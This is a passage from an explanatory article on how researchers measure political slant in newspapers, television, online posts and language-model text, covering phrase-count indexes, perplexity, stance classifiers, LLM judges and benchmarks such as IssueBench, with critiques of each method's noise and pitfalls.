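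The real newspapers show a related problem. In 2005, congressional Republicans chose "death tax" over "estate tax" 89% of the time, compared with 15% for Democrats. The conservative *Washington Times* chose it 43% of the time and the *Washington Post* 7%. On this pair of phrases, the *Times* would rank as a moderate and the *Post* as further left than the average Democrat, probably because journalists of all kinds prefer the official term, "estate tax". The gap between the newspapers is informative, but their distance from the politicians partly reflects how news writing differs from political speech.

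One phrase can also dominate a newspaper's score. The *Chicago Defender*, a newspaper with a mainly Black readership, scored more than 13 standard deviations from the average. A large share of its matches were for "African American", which Democrats in Congress use much more than Republicans do. Gentzkow and Shapiro removed the newspaper from their analysis, which was reasonable for a study of 433 newspapers. But the same distortion could occur less visibly in any outlet that often covers a topic one party talks about more.

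### Noise in the index

Gentzkow and Shapiro checked the method by scoring members of Congress. The scores correlated at 0.61 with the members' actual ideology, so ideology accounts for about 37% of the variation in scores (0.61 squared) and noise for the other 63%. Gentzkow and Shapiro suggest assuming a similar share of noise for newspapers.

This is a lot of noise, given that the average newspaper used the listed phrases over 13,000 times in 2005. The true share of noise may be even higher, because the economists used the same members of Congress to choose the phrases, fit the lines and test the scores.

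Newspapers have no true ideology to check a slant index against. Gentzkow and Shapiro instead compared their index with ratings from Mondo Times, a website where readers place newspapers on a scale from liberal to conservative, and found a correlation of 0.40. This correlation is better than it looks, because noise in the index would limit it to about 0.61 even if the ratings were perfect. The ratings were also flawed, since most newspapers had only a few and readers were judging the opinion pages as well as the news. But the comparison included only newspapers with at least 25,000 uses of the listed phrases, and the index would probably match the ratings less well for smaller newspapers.

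An index this noisy can still be useful for studying averages, because the noise in individual scores partly averages out over hundreds of newspapers. Gentzkow and Shapiro studied why newspapers differ and found that the politics of a newspaper's potential readers explained about 20% of the variation in measured slant, while the identity of its owner explained far less. The noise is still a problem when comparing just two newspapers.

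The researcher's settings add some uncertainty too. The headline cutoffs were arbitrary, although tightening them did not change Gentzkow and Shapiro's results. In *Making Political Text Scaling Comparable*, Parschan (2026) varied the settings of 17 other methods for placing political texts on a left-right scale. For 13 of them, shifts caused by the settings that moved all parties the same way explained less than 10% of the remaining variation. That figure excludes changes in the parties' order, and some methods with a figure near zero reversed left and right in 19% to 53% of runs. The Gentzkow-Shapiro index avoids this reversal because the members' known positions fix the direction of the scale.

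### Differences that arise by chance

The index places one speaker or newspaper on a scale. A related task is measuring how differently two groups speak. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019) showed in *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices* that the obvious way to do this can be very inaccurate.

Their measure of partisanship is the probability that a listener would assign to a speaker's true party after hearing one phrase, averaged over everything the two parties say. The listener starts out thinking that the speaker is equally likely to belong to either party. If a phrase makes up 3 in every 1,000 phrases that Republicans say and 1 in every 1,000 that Democrats say, a listener who hears it should be 75% sure that the speaker is a Republican. A value of 50% means that the two parties use each phrase at the same rate.

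The difficulty is that nobody knows the true rates, and the obvious substitute is to count. Suppose the parties do talk identically, and a phrase occurs only once in the whole record. Whichever party happened to say it, the count makes the phrase look like a perfect sign of that party, so the estimate for it is 100% when it should be 50%. If the phrase occurs twice, both uses come from the same party half the time, and the estimate averages 75%. When both parties speak equally often, the expected estimate for a phrase with n uses is

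50% + 50%/n

This gives 55% for ten uses and 50.5% for a hundred. The error is always in the same direction, so collecting more rare phrases doesn't cancel it out.

Gentzkow and colleagues analysed 508,352 distinct two-word phrases in speeches in Congress from 1873 to 2016. Members said about 99% of them fewer than 200 times in any one session. Simple counting suggested that the parties' language was much more distinct in the past than it is now. To test this, the researchers assigned speakers to parties at random, which should bring the estimate down to 50%, the level expected by chance. It stayed well above 50% and rose and fell over the decades much as the real estimate did, so the apparent trend in partisanship mostly reflected how much text each session had produced.

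They corrected the problem in two ways. The first leaves out each speaker in turn, estimates how partisan each phrase is from everyone else's speeches, and then applies the result to the speaker who was left out. This prevents a speaker's own quirks from making their phrases look partisan. The second, which they prefer, adds a penalty for every difference between the parties that the model includes, so the estimated difference for a phrase stays at zero unless the evidence is strong enough to outweigh the penalty. It also adjusts for characteristics such as the speaker's state and gender, so that southern vocabulary doesn't count as Republican just because many southerners are Republicans.

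When parties were assigned at random, both corrected estimates were close to 50%. With the real parties, the penalised method gave an estimated probability that a listener would assign to the speaker's true party after a one-minute speech. This was 54% in 1873–75, 57% in 1989–90 and 73% in 2007–09. Most of the increase came from the different words the parties used for the same topic, such as "death tax" and "estate tax", and much less from the topics they chose.

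The warning applies to any comparison with a large vocabulary and little text, including comparisons of chatbot text, which Rozado later analyzed using partisan phrases. The random-assignment test is easy to copy. If a method finds a difference between two sets of essays after someone shuffles their labels, the difference is an artifact.

### Accuracy outside Congress

Widmer, Abed Meraim and colleagues (2020) applied the penalised method to 718 local newspapers in *Media Slant is Contagious*. They trained the model on congressional speeches, using only the 14,224 phrases that also occurred in the newspapers. This removes phrases that only politicians use, but doesn't help with phrases that politicians and newspapers use for different reasons.

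Their results also show that newspapers differ little in slant compared with the parties. They estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in local viewing of Fox News moved a newspaper's slant to the right by half a standard deviation, or roughly a tenth of the gap between Republican and Democratic speeches. A standard deviation among newspapers is therefore only about a fifth of that gap. A measurement error too small to matter much when sorting politicians by party could change the ranking of many newspapers.

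The clearest evidence of lost accuracy comes from television. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict the ideology of members of Congress, as measured by their votes, from the 1,000 most partisan two-word phrases in Congress. Its predictions correlated at 0.849 with the ideology of members excluded from its training data. When they applied the model to 250 segments of television news, the correlation with ratings by three trained assistants, on a scale from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, was only 0.225. On a separate set of segments, labelled by other researchers for an earlier study, it was 0.119.

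Dutta and colleagues conclude that partisan language differs between Congress and television. This is probably right, but the short length of the television segments may also have lowered the correlation. A segment had about 800 words, or five minutes of airtime, and may have contained very few of the 1,000 phrases. The newspaper correlation of 0.40 came from a whole year of articles for each newspaper, so the difference between the two correlations doesn't show that television is harder to score than print. Averaging the segments of each programme would have made the comparison fairer.

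The other difference is that raters can notice when an anchor praises or attacks a party without using a partisan phrase, which a phrase count would miss. Dutta and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the segments, and its ratings correlated with the assistants' at 0.92. In a much larger sample, eight features of a segment explained 73% of the variation in GPT-4o's scores. The strongest was whether the segment reinforced Republican viewpoints, which raised the score by about 17 points on a 100-point scale. Criticism and blame of each party also mattered.

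The 0.92 correlation is probably somewhat higher than a random sample of television news would give. The researchers chose the 250 segments to cover the full range of GPT-4o's own scores, and correlations tend to be higher when a sample contains many extreme cases. A random sample would have far more segments near the middle.

They also tried a word-choice method based on the work of Gentzkow and colleagues, with television as the reference text. It measured how easily a listener could tell a cable news segment from the news on ABC, CBS and NBC. The results correlated at 0.819 with human ratings of 224 segments. This figure is harder to interpret because a segment can differ from network news without being left-wing or right-wing. Still, it suggests that counting words can work quite well on television when the reference text is also television.

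Boxell, Conway and Longuet-Marx (2026), in *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News*, also replaced congressional speech with a reference closer to the text they wanted to score. They collected 182,538 links to news articles that politicians shared on Twitter, and trained models to predict from an article's text whether a Republican or a Democrat shared it. They compared three models: RoBERTa, a language model that reads words in context; FastText, a simpler classifier; and a phrase-based classifier that follows Gentzkow and colleagues.

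The three models were tested on political news articles from 2013 that online workers had rated for how favourable they were to each party, without seeing the outlet's name. All three models' scores had a positive rank correlation with the ratings, and RoBERTa's was the highest. It put over 70% of the clearly partisan articles in the correct half of the ranking, compared with 50% for guessing. The phrase-based classifier was trained on the same articles as RoBERTa, so its lower accuracy can't be due to worse training data and seems to come from ignoring context.

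A different risk of training on news articles is that the model may learn to recognise the newspaper. Boxell and colleagues tracked journalists who changed employer and found that their slant moved about 77% of the way from the old outlet's average to the new one's. If the model were partly detecting house style, a journalist's score would jump after a move even if the politics of their writing stayed the same. The model's accuracy was 76.9% on outlets missing from its training data, compared with 83.1% when the same outlets could appear in both the training and test data. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.139), but the comparison used only five splits of the data, so it can't rule out a real effect.

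Changing the reference also changes the neutral point. This measure runs from 0 (most Democratic) to 1 (most Republican), and 0.5 means that an article looks equally likely to have come from either party's politicians. The *Wall Street Journal*, which people usually regard as friendlier to Republicans, averaged 0.44. That is to the right of the *New York Times* (0.26) but to the left of both the midpoint and the average for all newspapers (0.47).

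## How is partisan vocabulary scored in model text?

The economists' method needs only text and a record of how each party talks, so researchers can use it on a chatbot's essays as well as on a newspaper. Rozado applied it to language models in a January 2025 report published by the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, and knew of no earlier study that had done so. He listed partisan phrases from speeches in Congress, had 28 models write about politics, and measured which party each model's use of the phrases matched more closely.

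### The phrase list and the prompts

Rozado started with remarks in the Congressional Record from 2010 to 2022. He removed 409 common words such as "and", along with words that members of Congress overuse, such as "chairman" and "yielded". He then counted every two-word phrase and ranked them by the chi-square statistic that Gentzkow and Shapiro had used.

Some of the top phrases were rare outside Congress, so he checked the phrases against 5,000 *New York Times* articles from each of the same years. He kept only those among the newspaper's 200,000 most frequent phrases, dropped the 100 most frequent, which included place names such as "New York", and then took the top 1,000 for each party. The Democratic list includes "affordable care", "gun violence", "minimum wage" and "voting rights". The Republican list includes "balanced budget", "southern border", "job creators" and "tax increases".

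The choice of newspaper could matter. Boxell and colleagues' measure, built from politicians' tweets, put the *New York Times* well towards the Democratic end. Filtering with a newspaper that avoids Republican wording would remove more distinctive Republican phrases and leave blander ones such as "fiscal year". The cutoff of 200,000 is generous, so the effect is probably small, but repeating the filter with a conservative newspaper would be an easy check.

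Each model then wrote policy recommendations and comments on public figures. For each of 27 policy topics, it answered 30 prompts, such as "Discuss ways in which the U.S. could refine its policies concerning" immigration. For each of 290 public figures (presidents, senators, governors, judges, journalists and foreign leaders), it answered 15 prompts, such as a request for the most important facts about the person. Each model therefore produced 810 recommendations and 4,350 comments. Because the comments are 84% of the texts, the score depends heavily on how a model describes politicians and journalists.

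### Distance from each party

For each model, Rozado counted how often each of the 2,000 phrases occurred and worked out its share of the total. He did the same for Democrats and for Republicans in Congress. He then compared the shares using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. If p and q are the shares of a phrase in texts P and Q, and m is the average of p and q, the divergence is

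JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

The sums run over all the phrases. The divergence is 0 if the two texts use the phrases in the same proportions and 1 if they have no phrases in common. If a coin toss decides which of two speakers says a phrase, the divergence is the average information, in bits, that the phrase gives a listener about who is speaking.

The slant score is the difference between two divergences:

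score = JSD(model, Democrats) − JSD(model, Republicans)

A negative score means that the model's phrases are closer to the Democrats'.

For example, suppose the list has only two phrases, "health insurance" and "fiscal year". Democrats use them in the proportions (0.8, 0.2), Republicans in the proportions (0.2, 0.8) and the model in the proportions (0.6, 0.4). The average of the model's and the Democrats' proportions is (0.7, 0.3). The Democrats' sum is 0.8 log₂(0.8/0.7) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.3) = 0.037, and the model's is 0.6 log₂(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.3) = 0.033. The average of the two sums is the divergence, about 0.035. The same calculation for the Republicans gives about 0.125. The score is 0.035 − 0.125 = −0.09, so the model's use of these phrases is closer to the Democrats'.

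The table shows how other texts would score with the same two phrases.

| Text | "health insurance" | "fiscal year" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only "health insurance" | 1 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Same as the Democrats | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.28 |
| The model in the example | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.09 |
| Uses both equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mild Republican mix | 0.4 | 0.6 | +0.09 |
| Same as the Republicans | 0.2 | 0.8 | +0.28 |

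The score shows which party a model's mix of partisan phrases resembles, but not how much partisan language the model uses. A model that uses ten partisan phrases in a million words gets the same score as one that uses ten thousand in the same proportions. Frequent phrases also count for more than rare ones, so a few dozen common phrases of the 2,000 on the list could largely determine the score.

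The choice of formula seems to matter little. Rozado got similar results with the Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, and with a comparison based on the logarithms of the phrase frequencies.

### Scores for 28 models

All 20 conversational (instruction-tuned) models scored closer to the Democrats. They included GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and an early version of Grok, so the results describe models from 2024 or earlier. The 6 base models leaned the same way, but much less.

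The other two models were LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, experimental models whose training included politically skewed text. They are a useful test because their intended slant is known in advance. LeftwingGPT scored strongly Democratic, but RightwingGPT scored only slightly Republican.

Rozado also tested the method on 1 million articles that 48 news outlets published between 2017 and 2023. He scored each outlet for each year and compared the scores with ratings from AllSides, a company that classifies outlets as left, lean left, centre, lean right or right. The correlation was 0.80, compared with 0.40 between Gentzkow and Shapiro's index and readers' ratings.

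The higher figure is encouraging, but it came from an easier test. Rozado's outlets ranged from left to right, while most of the newspapers in the older study were local papers that differed little from one another, and a wide range makes a high correlation easier to get. Each of Rozado's points also pools about 3,000 articles or more, which removes much of the noise. The comparison has about 300 points, but each outlet appears up to seven times, once per year, so the evidence is closer to 48 independent cases.

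The models are harder to tell apart than the outlets because all 20 conversational models fell on the same political side. A method that can distinguish left-wing from right-wing websites may still be unable to distinguish GPT-4o from Gemini.

### Where zero lies

The news test supports the order of the scores but not the position of zero, because adding the same number to every outlet's score would leave the correlation at 0.80. The claim that all 20 models lean towards the Democrats depends on zero being in the right place.

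Rozado offers two possible explanations for RightwingGPT's weak score. LeftwingGPT may be more slanted than RightwingGPT, or Democratic phrases such as "health insurance" and "domestic violence" may be more common in everyday English than Republican ones such as "fiscal year" and "marine corps". He calls the second explanation speculative because it is hard to establish what everyday English looks like.

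The two-phrase example shows how the second explanation would work. Suppose people with no interest in politics use "health insurance" 60% of the time and "fiscal year" 40% of the time, so ordinary English scores −0.09. If training moved one model 20 percentage points towards the Democratic phrase and another 20 points towards the Republican phrase, they would score −0.28 and +0.09. Both would have moved about equally far from ordinary English, but the first would look strongly Democratic and the second barely Republican, which is the pattern Rozado found.

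If this explanation is right, a model that writes exactly like the average person will get a Democratic score. The result for the 20 models would then be weaker evidence of a left lean than it appears. The shift would affect the models' ranking much less, since it applies to all of them.

Base models imitate text from across the internet, so their scores give a rough check on how much of the conversational models' lean comes from ordinary usage. The base models scored mildly Democratic, which could be because everyday English favours Democratic phrases or because the training text leans left. The conversational models scored further in that direction, so ordinary usage probably doesn't account for their whole lean. But Rozado points out that base models often write incoherently or ignore the request, and this could hide some of their slant, since text that strays from health policy, for example,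 won't contain many phrases about it.

Researchers could set a better zero point by giving the same prompts to Democrats, Republicans and independents and scoring their answers with the same list. It would take less work to use the average score of the outlets that AllSides rates as centre, which Rozado's data already contain. News writing would still differ from policy advice, but that would move zero from the midpoint between two groups of politicians to a kind of text that more people read.

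### Posts and comments with few partisan phrases

Later studies have used partisan phrases to score much shorter texts. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* used 47 left-leaning and 51 right-leaning phrases to score posts on Moltbook, a social network whose users are AI agents, programs that use a language model to act on a person's behalf. The study covered posts by 10,659 agents from the site's first week, as well as tweets by the agents' owners.

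The method could score only about 10% of agents because the rest used no openly partisan vocabulary. This is unsurprising, since half of the agents had posted at most twice and the most common topic was AI. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also placed every agent on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right). It was told to score non-political text near zero, so its wider coverage came largely from giving near-zero scores to agents that hadn't written about politics.

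In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) scored 6.9 million posts and comments from Reddit's largest political forum to find out whether the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had changed the discussion. They could only estimate which comments a model had helped to write, so most of the text they scored may be human.

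Similar studies had kept using phrases from 2005, so Wang and colleagues built a new dictionary from the 2021 Congressional Record. Each phrase has a weight that depends on which members of Congress used it, and the weights of the phrases in a comment determine its score. The Democratic phrases include "American rescue plan" and "low vaccination rates", and the Republican ones include "critical race theory" and "high gas prices". "Federal income tax" is on both lists, but one of those entries must be a mistake, because each list is supposed to contain phrases that its party used more often than the other.

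The paper compares the phrase scores with seven machine-learning classifiers that label political text. All seven correlations were positive but close to zero, though the paper calls them modest. The classifier that agreed best explained 0.1% of the variation in the phrase scores, a correlation of about 0.03. All seven correlations were statistically significant because, with 6.9 million comments, even a negligible relationship is.

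The main reason is probably that most comments contain none of the phrases. Half of the comments by authors with a measurable lean were 21 words or shorter. At least half of all comments scored zero, so a phrase count can't rank them against each other. Averaging the scores by author before comparing them with the classifiers would have been a fairer test.

The sparse scores may also explain the paper's main finding, that liberal authors became more liberal after ChatGPT's release and conservative authors more conservative. Wang and colleagues classified authors by their average phrase score from June to November 2021. They then compared the change in scores after November 2022 with the change after November 2021. But the months before the 2021 change fell within the period they had used to classify the authors.

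This creates regression to the mean. Some authors count as liberal only because they happened to use a Democratic phrase or two in those months. Their later comments will look more neutral even if their politics stay the same. The table shows the average changes implied by the paper's estimates, compared with September to November 2021. Negative numbers are more liberal.

| Period | Liberal-leaning authors | Conservative-leaning authors |
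|---|---|---|
| September–November 2021 | 0 | 0 |
| December 2021–February 2022 | +0.0029 | −0.0029 |
| September–November 2022 | +0.0043 | −0.0020 |
| December 2022–February 2023 (after ChatGPT) | +0.0042 | −0.0023 |

Scores hardly changed when ChatGPT came out. The large change came a year earlier, when both groups moved towards the centre as soon as the classification period ended. The paper subtracts this earlier change from the later one, which produces nearly all of the estimated effect.

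The effect was also almost four times as large among less active authors. Wang and colleagues think these authors relied more on ChatGPT. But less active authors also had the fewest comments to average, so regression to the mean would affect them most.

### What a phrase count misreads

Sparse data make a score noisy, but other errors can push it in the wrong direction even when there is plenty of text. The sentences in this table are invented, but the phrases are on Rozado's lists.

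| Sentence | Counts as | More natural reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Congress should fund this with tax increases on the richest households." | Republican | left |
| "A higher minimum wage would put small shops out of business." | Democratic | right |
| "People who call billionaires 'job creators' have the economics backwards." | Republican | left |
| "The senator voted to repeal the Affordable Care Act." | Democratic | a fact about an opponent of the law |
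| "He served in the Marine Corps before law school." | Republican | no slant |

A party may use a phrase often because it opposes what the phrase names. Republicans talk about "tax increases" largely to argue against them, so counting phrases scores a model that recommends tax increases as Republican. Quotation and negation cause similar errors, because text that repeats one side's words to rebut them is scored as favoring that side.

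Names and biographies are a particular concern for Rozado's scores because most of his texts were about people. "Affordable Care Act" counts as a Democratic phrase, but a model can hardly describe Barack Obama's presidency without using it, and will also use it when describing the Republicans who tried to repeal the law.

A model may also copy phrases from the prompt. "Voting rights" is both one of Rozado's 27 topics and a phrase on his Democratic list. Any model that answers the question will repeat the phrase, whatever it recommends. Second Amendment rights, another topic, may have the opposite effect, and it isn't clear which side gains overall. Since every model got the same topics, copying probably distorts the zero point more than the ranking. Researchers can reduce the problem by ignoring any phrase that appears in the prompt.

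Topic choice is harder to deal with because it can be a real form of slant. Suppose two models answer a question about reducing crime, and one writes about gun violence while the other writes about the southern border. A phrase count separates them correctly if the aim is to detect which issues a model stresses. But if one user had asked about a school shooting and the other about drug smuggling, the same scores would reflect the users' questions. The count is therefore easiest to interpret when every model answers the same narrow prompts.

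Phrase lists also go out of date. "Covid relief bill" and "Afghan security forces" were strongly Republican phrases in 2021, but a model writing about current policy is unlikely to use either. Dutta and colleagues took their phrases from speeches from 2015 and 2016 and applied them to television from 2013 to 2025, which may be one reason the phrases transferred so poorly. Rozado's list pools 13 years of speeches, so it depends less on any one year's news, but a phrase that became partisan only in 2022 would be unlikely to appear on it.

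The choice of words can reverse a result. Parschan tested a related method that scores texts by how closely their words are associated with short lists of left-wing and right-wing "seed" words. He applied it to German party manifestos, changing only the seed words. The method placed the AfD, a far-right party, on the far right when the seeds were the German words for "left" and "right", but on the far left when the seeds were chosen by another published procedure. Seed-word scoring is more sensitive to its word list than a count based on known party members, but the example shows why a study should report its list and try at least one other.

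The most basic limitation of phrase counts is that they are unreliable for short texts. Suppose a model uses Democratic phrases 60% of the time, and each phrase is an independent draw. Republican phrases will be in the majority in about 32% of texts with five partisan phrases, but in only about 2% of texts with 100. A text with a single partisan phrase gets an extreme score whatever the phrase is. In the earlier table, for example, the text that used only "health insurance" scored further from zero than the Democrats themselves. Phrase counts are therefore suitable for scoring thousands of pooled answers, but not a single essay.

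### Predicting party texts instead

Another approach avoids phrase lists altogether. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, measured how well models predict text that politicians have already written. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word), given the tokens before it. Perplexity summarises how surprising a whole text is to the model:

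perplexity = 2^(−(1/L) log₂ P)

Here P is the probability of the whole text and L is its number of tokens. If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/8, the perplexity is 8, as if the model had to choose among eight equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity means the text is easier to predict.

Lerner and Yvon tested ten models (five base models and their instruction-tuned versions) on party manifestos and parliamentary speeches in 37 languages. Models split words into tokens differently, so the researchers also measured surprise per character. They matched the parties' manifestos and national speeches by length, because longer texts were easier to predict.

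In each of ten languages, five party families were ranked from 0 (hardest to predict) to 4 (easiest), so each would average 2 if a model treated them equally. For the largest base model, Llama 3.1 70B, social democrats averaged 3.3, conservatives 2.4, other left-wing parties 2.1, liberals 1.8 and nationalists 0.4. The other models gave similar results.

Conservative manifestos were easier to predict than those of liberals or the more radical left, so the pattern is not a simple left lean. In speeches from the European Parliament, the same model predicted the main centre-left and centre-right groups almost equally well, with perplexities of 17.7 and 17.8. Speeches by the Greens and their allies were harder to predict, at 21.0, as were those by members outside any group, at 21.7.

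Across the eight European party groupings, those whose speeches were less predictable to a model also tended to have their speeches translated worse by it. The correlation between unpredictability and translation quality ranged from −0.52 to −0.95, depending on the model and the quality measure.

Lerner and Yvon's results for base and instruction-tuned models seem to conflict with Rozado's. Rozado found a much stronger lean in conversational models than in base models, while Lerner and Yvon found that the perplexities of a model's two versions correlated at 0.97 or higher across parties. They conclude that instruction tuning hardly affects political fairness. This is reasonable for how well models predict and translate party texts, but too broad for what models write, because further training can change which arguments a model offers a user without changing which speeches it predicts well.

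Perplexity improves on a phrase count by using every word in its context, and it works for base models that can't answer questions. But researchers need the probabilities the model assigns to a given text, which companies with closed models often don't provide. A party's speeches may also have low perplexity because they are formulaic or because the model saw them in training, and neither would make the model take that party's side in an essay.

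## How are stance and framing scored in essays and policy answers?

A phrase count can't tell whether an essay calls for tax increases or argues against them. To score the argument itself, researchers use a stance classifier, a comparison with reference texts written from each side, or an LLM judge that follows a rubric (written scoring instructions). Here is an invented paragraph that a model might write about immigration:

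> Immigrants start businesses and take jobs that employers struggle to fill. Some towns have run short of housing and school places for new arrivals. Congress should issue more work visas and hire more border officers so that people come legally.

The table shows plausible results for this paragraph. The numbers are invented too.

| Method | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Stance classifier | The paragraph and the statement "Congress should admit more immigrants" | "Agrees", with 90% confidence |
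| Reference texts | The paragraph and two sets of essays, for and against immigration | Similarity of 0.70 to the "for" essays and 0.68 to the "against" essays, so almost neutral |
| LLM judge | The paragraph and a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con" | 2, "mostly pro" |

A stance classifier is usually a small language model trained on human-labeled texts. Faulborn and colleagues used one on answers to survey statements. The result depends on which statement the text is compared with. The classifier would probably also label the paragraph as agreeing with "Congress should strengthen border security", which Americans associate with the right. Classifiers also make more mistakes on texts that differ from their training examples.

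A zero-shot classifier avoids the training step because the researcher gives it a list of possible labels. *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025) scored six models this way. DeepSeek Chat answered only 12.7% of the prompts, while the others answered at least 99.3%. The study left refusals out of all but one of its metrics, so DeepSeek Chat's score mostly reflects the eighth of the prompts it answered.

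Researchers compare a text with reference texts by using a model that turns each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, but embeddings often capture the topic better than the position. "Congress should issue more visas" and "Congress should not issue more visas" use nearly the same words and will usually get similar embeddings. In the example, the sentences about housing and border officers make the paragraph resemble the essays against immigration, even though it supports issuing more visas.

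An LLM judge can assess the whole argument, and a researcher can change what it scores by rewriting the rubric. But if the rubric is vague, judges may score the same text differently. For example, if it doesn't explain how to treat the border officers, one judge may give the paragraph a 2 and another a 3. A judge may also have a political lean.

### Separating content from tone

In *Measuring Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Bang, Chen and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to separate the content of a model's output from its style. They had 11 open-weight models each write 1,000 news headlines on each of 14 topics.

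They measured stance on ten of the topics with reference texts, which each model wrote itself. For same-sex marriage, for example, the model wrote one set of headlines in favour and another against. The researchers then took each of the model's ordinary headlines and found the most similar one in each set. The score is

stance strength = |average similarity to "pro" − average similarity to "anti"|

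If the averages are 0.75 and 0.60, the model supports same-sex marriage with a strength of 0.15, or 15%. A model counts as neutral if the difference between the averages is not statistically significant.

Only 12 of the 110 combinations of model and topic were neutral. The models' output tended to be liberal on gun control and same-sex marriage, but on reproductive rights it was in favour for five models, against for five and neutral for one. Output from the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 supported reproductive rights (7.4%) and opposed immigration (14%).

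Each model wrote its own references, so the scores aren't on a common scale. Two models could write identical ordinary headlines and still get different scores if one wrote more extreme references. Using the same references for every model would fix this.

Factual headlines can also look partisan. "Same-Sex Marriage Now Legal in All 50 States" is true, but it resembles a headline supporting same-sex marriage. The larger Llama 2 model mentioned legalisation in 32% of its texts on the topic and scored 23%, while the 7-billion-parameter version mentioned it in 15% and scored 3.3%. Some of the gap in scores may reflect how often each model reported legal news.

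Bang and colleagues divided framing into content and style. For content, they checked which of 15 general frames, such as economics or morality, a headline used, and counted the people, places and organisations it named. For style, they used a classifier to label the tone towards each of these as positive, negative or neutral. By this scheme, the immigration paragraph has an economic frame and a positive tone towards immigrants.

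The results show that a stance score can miss large differences in framing. The smaller Llama 2 model and Yi 34B both supported same-sex marriage, but Llama mentioned the Supreme Court nearly twice as often as the average model and Yi mentioned it far less. Bang and colleagues only compared the models with each other, because it is very hard to define an ideally balanced set of headlines. Their framing scores can therefore show that two models differ, but not which one is slanted.

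### Realistic writing requests

Bang and colleagues used one basic prompt, so their results could depend on its wording. Röttger and colleagues designed IssueBench to average over thousands of prompts that resemble what people type.

The researchers started with 1.77 million opening messages from five collections of real conversations with chatbots. After filtering, they used GPT-4 to pick out about 32,000 that concerned politics. They grouped these by similarity and chose 212 issues by hand.

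About 8,700 of the political messages asked for help with writing. Four graduate students turned these into 3,916 different templates by replacing the issue with a blank and deleting any words that favoured a side. They kept the spelling mistakes, so one template begins "write me a poeem about". Each of the 212 issues has a neutral, a positive and a negative version, such as "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". Combining every version with every template gives 212 × 3 × 3,916 = 2,490,576 prompts.

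The experiments used 1,000 of the templates. Eight models, all from 2024 or earlier, answered each prompt five times, and Llama 3.1 70B labelled all 25.4 million responses on the five-point scale.

Röttger and colleagues say that a model has a clear stance on an issue if at least half of its responses to the neutral version get the same label, which can be "neutral". Every model had a clear stance on more than 70% of the issues. GPT-4o mini had one on 180 issues and was consistently positive or negative on 111 of them. Some of these one-sided stances are desirable, since few people want a balanced essay on domestic violence. GPT-4o mini was neutral on the ethics of abortion, but it consistently wrote in favour of gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions, which are contested in the United States.

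The models could usually argue either side when told to. When prompted to take a side, GPT-4o mini wrote consistently positive texts on 167 issues and consistently negative texts on 197. It often added an unrequested point for the other side, and was harder to steer away from positions it took strongly by default.

To measure partisan lean, the researchers matched 20 of the issues with answers from iSideWith, a website where volunteers vote on political questions. They put voters and models on the same scale:

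position = share in favour − share against

On average, the models were about 0.3 away from Democratic voters and about 0.8 from Republican voters. They were closer to the Democrats on 17 of the 20 issues.

The paper also describes the models as more extreme than either party's voters on 10 issues. On the death penalty, Democratic voters were almost evenly divided (−0.04), while the models scored around −0.5. But the scale treats "mostly con" and "only con" the same. A model that always writes a mild, hedged essay against the death penalty would score −1, the same as a party whose voters all oppose it. The comparison therefore shows that the models take one side more consistently than voters do, but it doesn't show that any single essay is extreme.

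The models also took very similar stances. Averaged over all issues, the largest Jensen-Shannon divergence between two models' stance labels was 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. IssueBench can therefore describe the lean these models share, but a ranking would show little difference between them. The models differed mainly on Chinese political issues, where the Chinese model Qwen was less critical than the others. Röttger (2025) reported that the final version of the study found the same divide, with Grok close to the other Western models and DeepSeek close to Qwen.

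The language of the prompt can also affect the stance of a response. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) used the same approach for 60 issues about the United States and China. On the Chinese issues, 10.9% of DeepSeek V3's responses in English were purely positive, compared with 30.2% in Chinese. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched human labels about equally well in both languages, so judging errors probably don't explain the difference.

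### Sentiment towards politicians

A text can also favour a side by describing its politicians more kindly. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) tested whether models rate the sentiment of the same sentence differently depending on which politician it names. Working in six languages, they put the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from news articles and had seven models label the sentiment towards the politician.

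A consistent model would give a sentence the same label whatever the name. The researchers measured departures from this with entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of names that get each label. If every name gets "neutral", H is 0. If 90% get "neutral" and 10% get "positive", H is about 0.47 bits. The inconsistency score is the average of H over all sentences.

Every model was inconsistent in every language. The researchers also compared average sentiment across political groups, because entropy doesn't show which politicians benefit. The models were more positive about politicians on the left, centre-left and centre, and more negative about those on the right and far right. Larger models had stronger biases.

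This experiment tests how models read political text, and a model that reads a sentence about a right-wing politician too negatively may still write a fair biography of one. But an LLM judge also has to read political text, so it could make the same error when scoring. Replacing the real names with invented ones reduced the inconsistency, and researchers could do the same before sending text to a judge.

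### The companies' own tests

In late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of political bias in open-ended responses. Both tests score how fairly a model treats the two sides, so neither places it on a left-right scale.

OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, and an emotionally charged one from each side. On immigration, the charged liberal prompt complains of "racist border militarization", while the charged conservative one says "Our country is being invaded". GPT-5 thinking graded the responses on five types of bias:

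- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view with similar language
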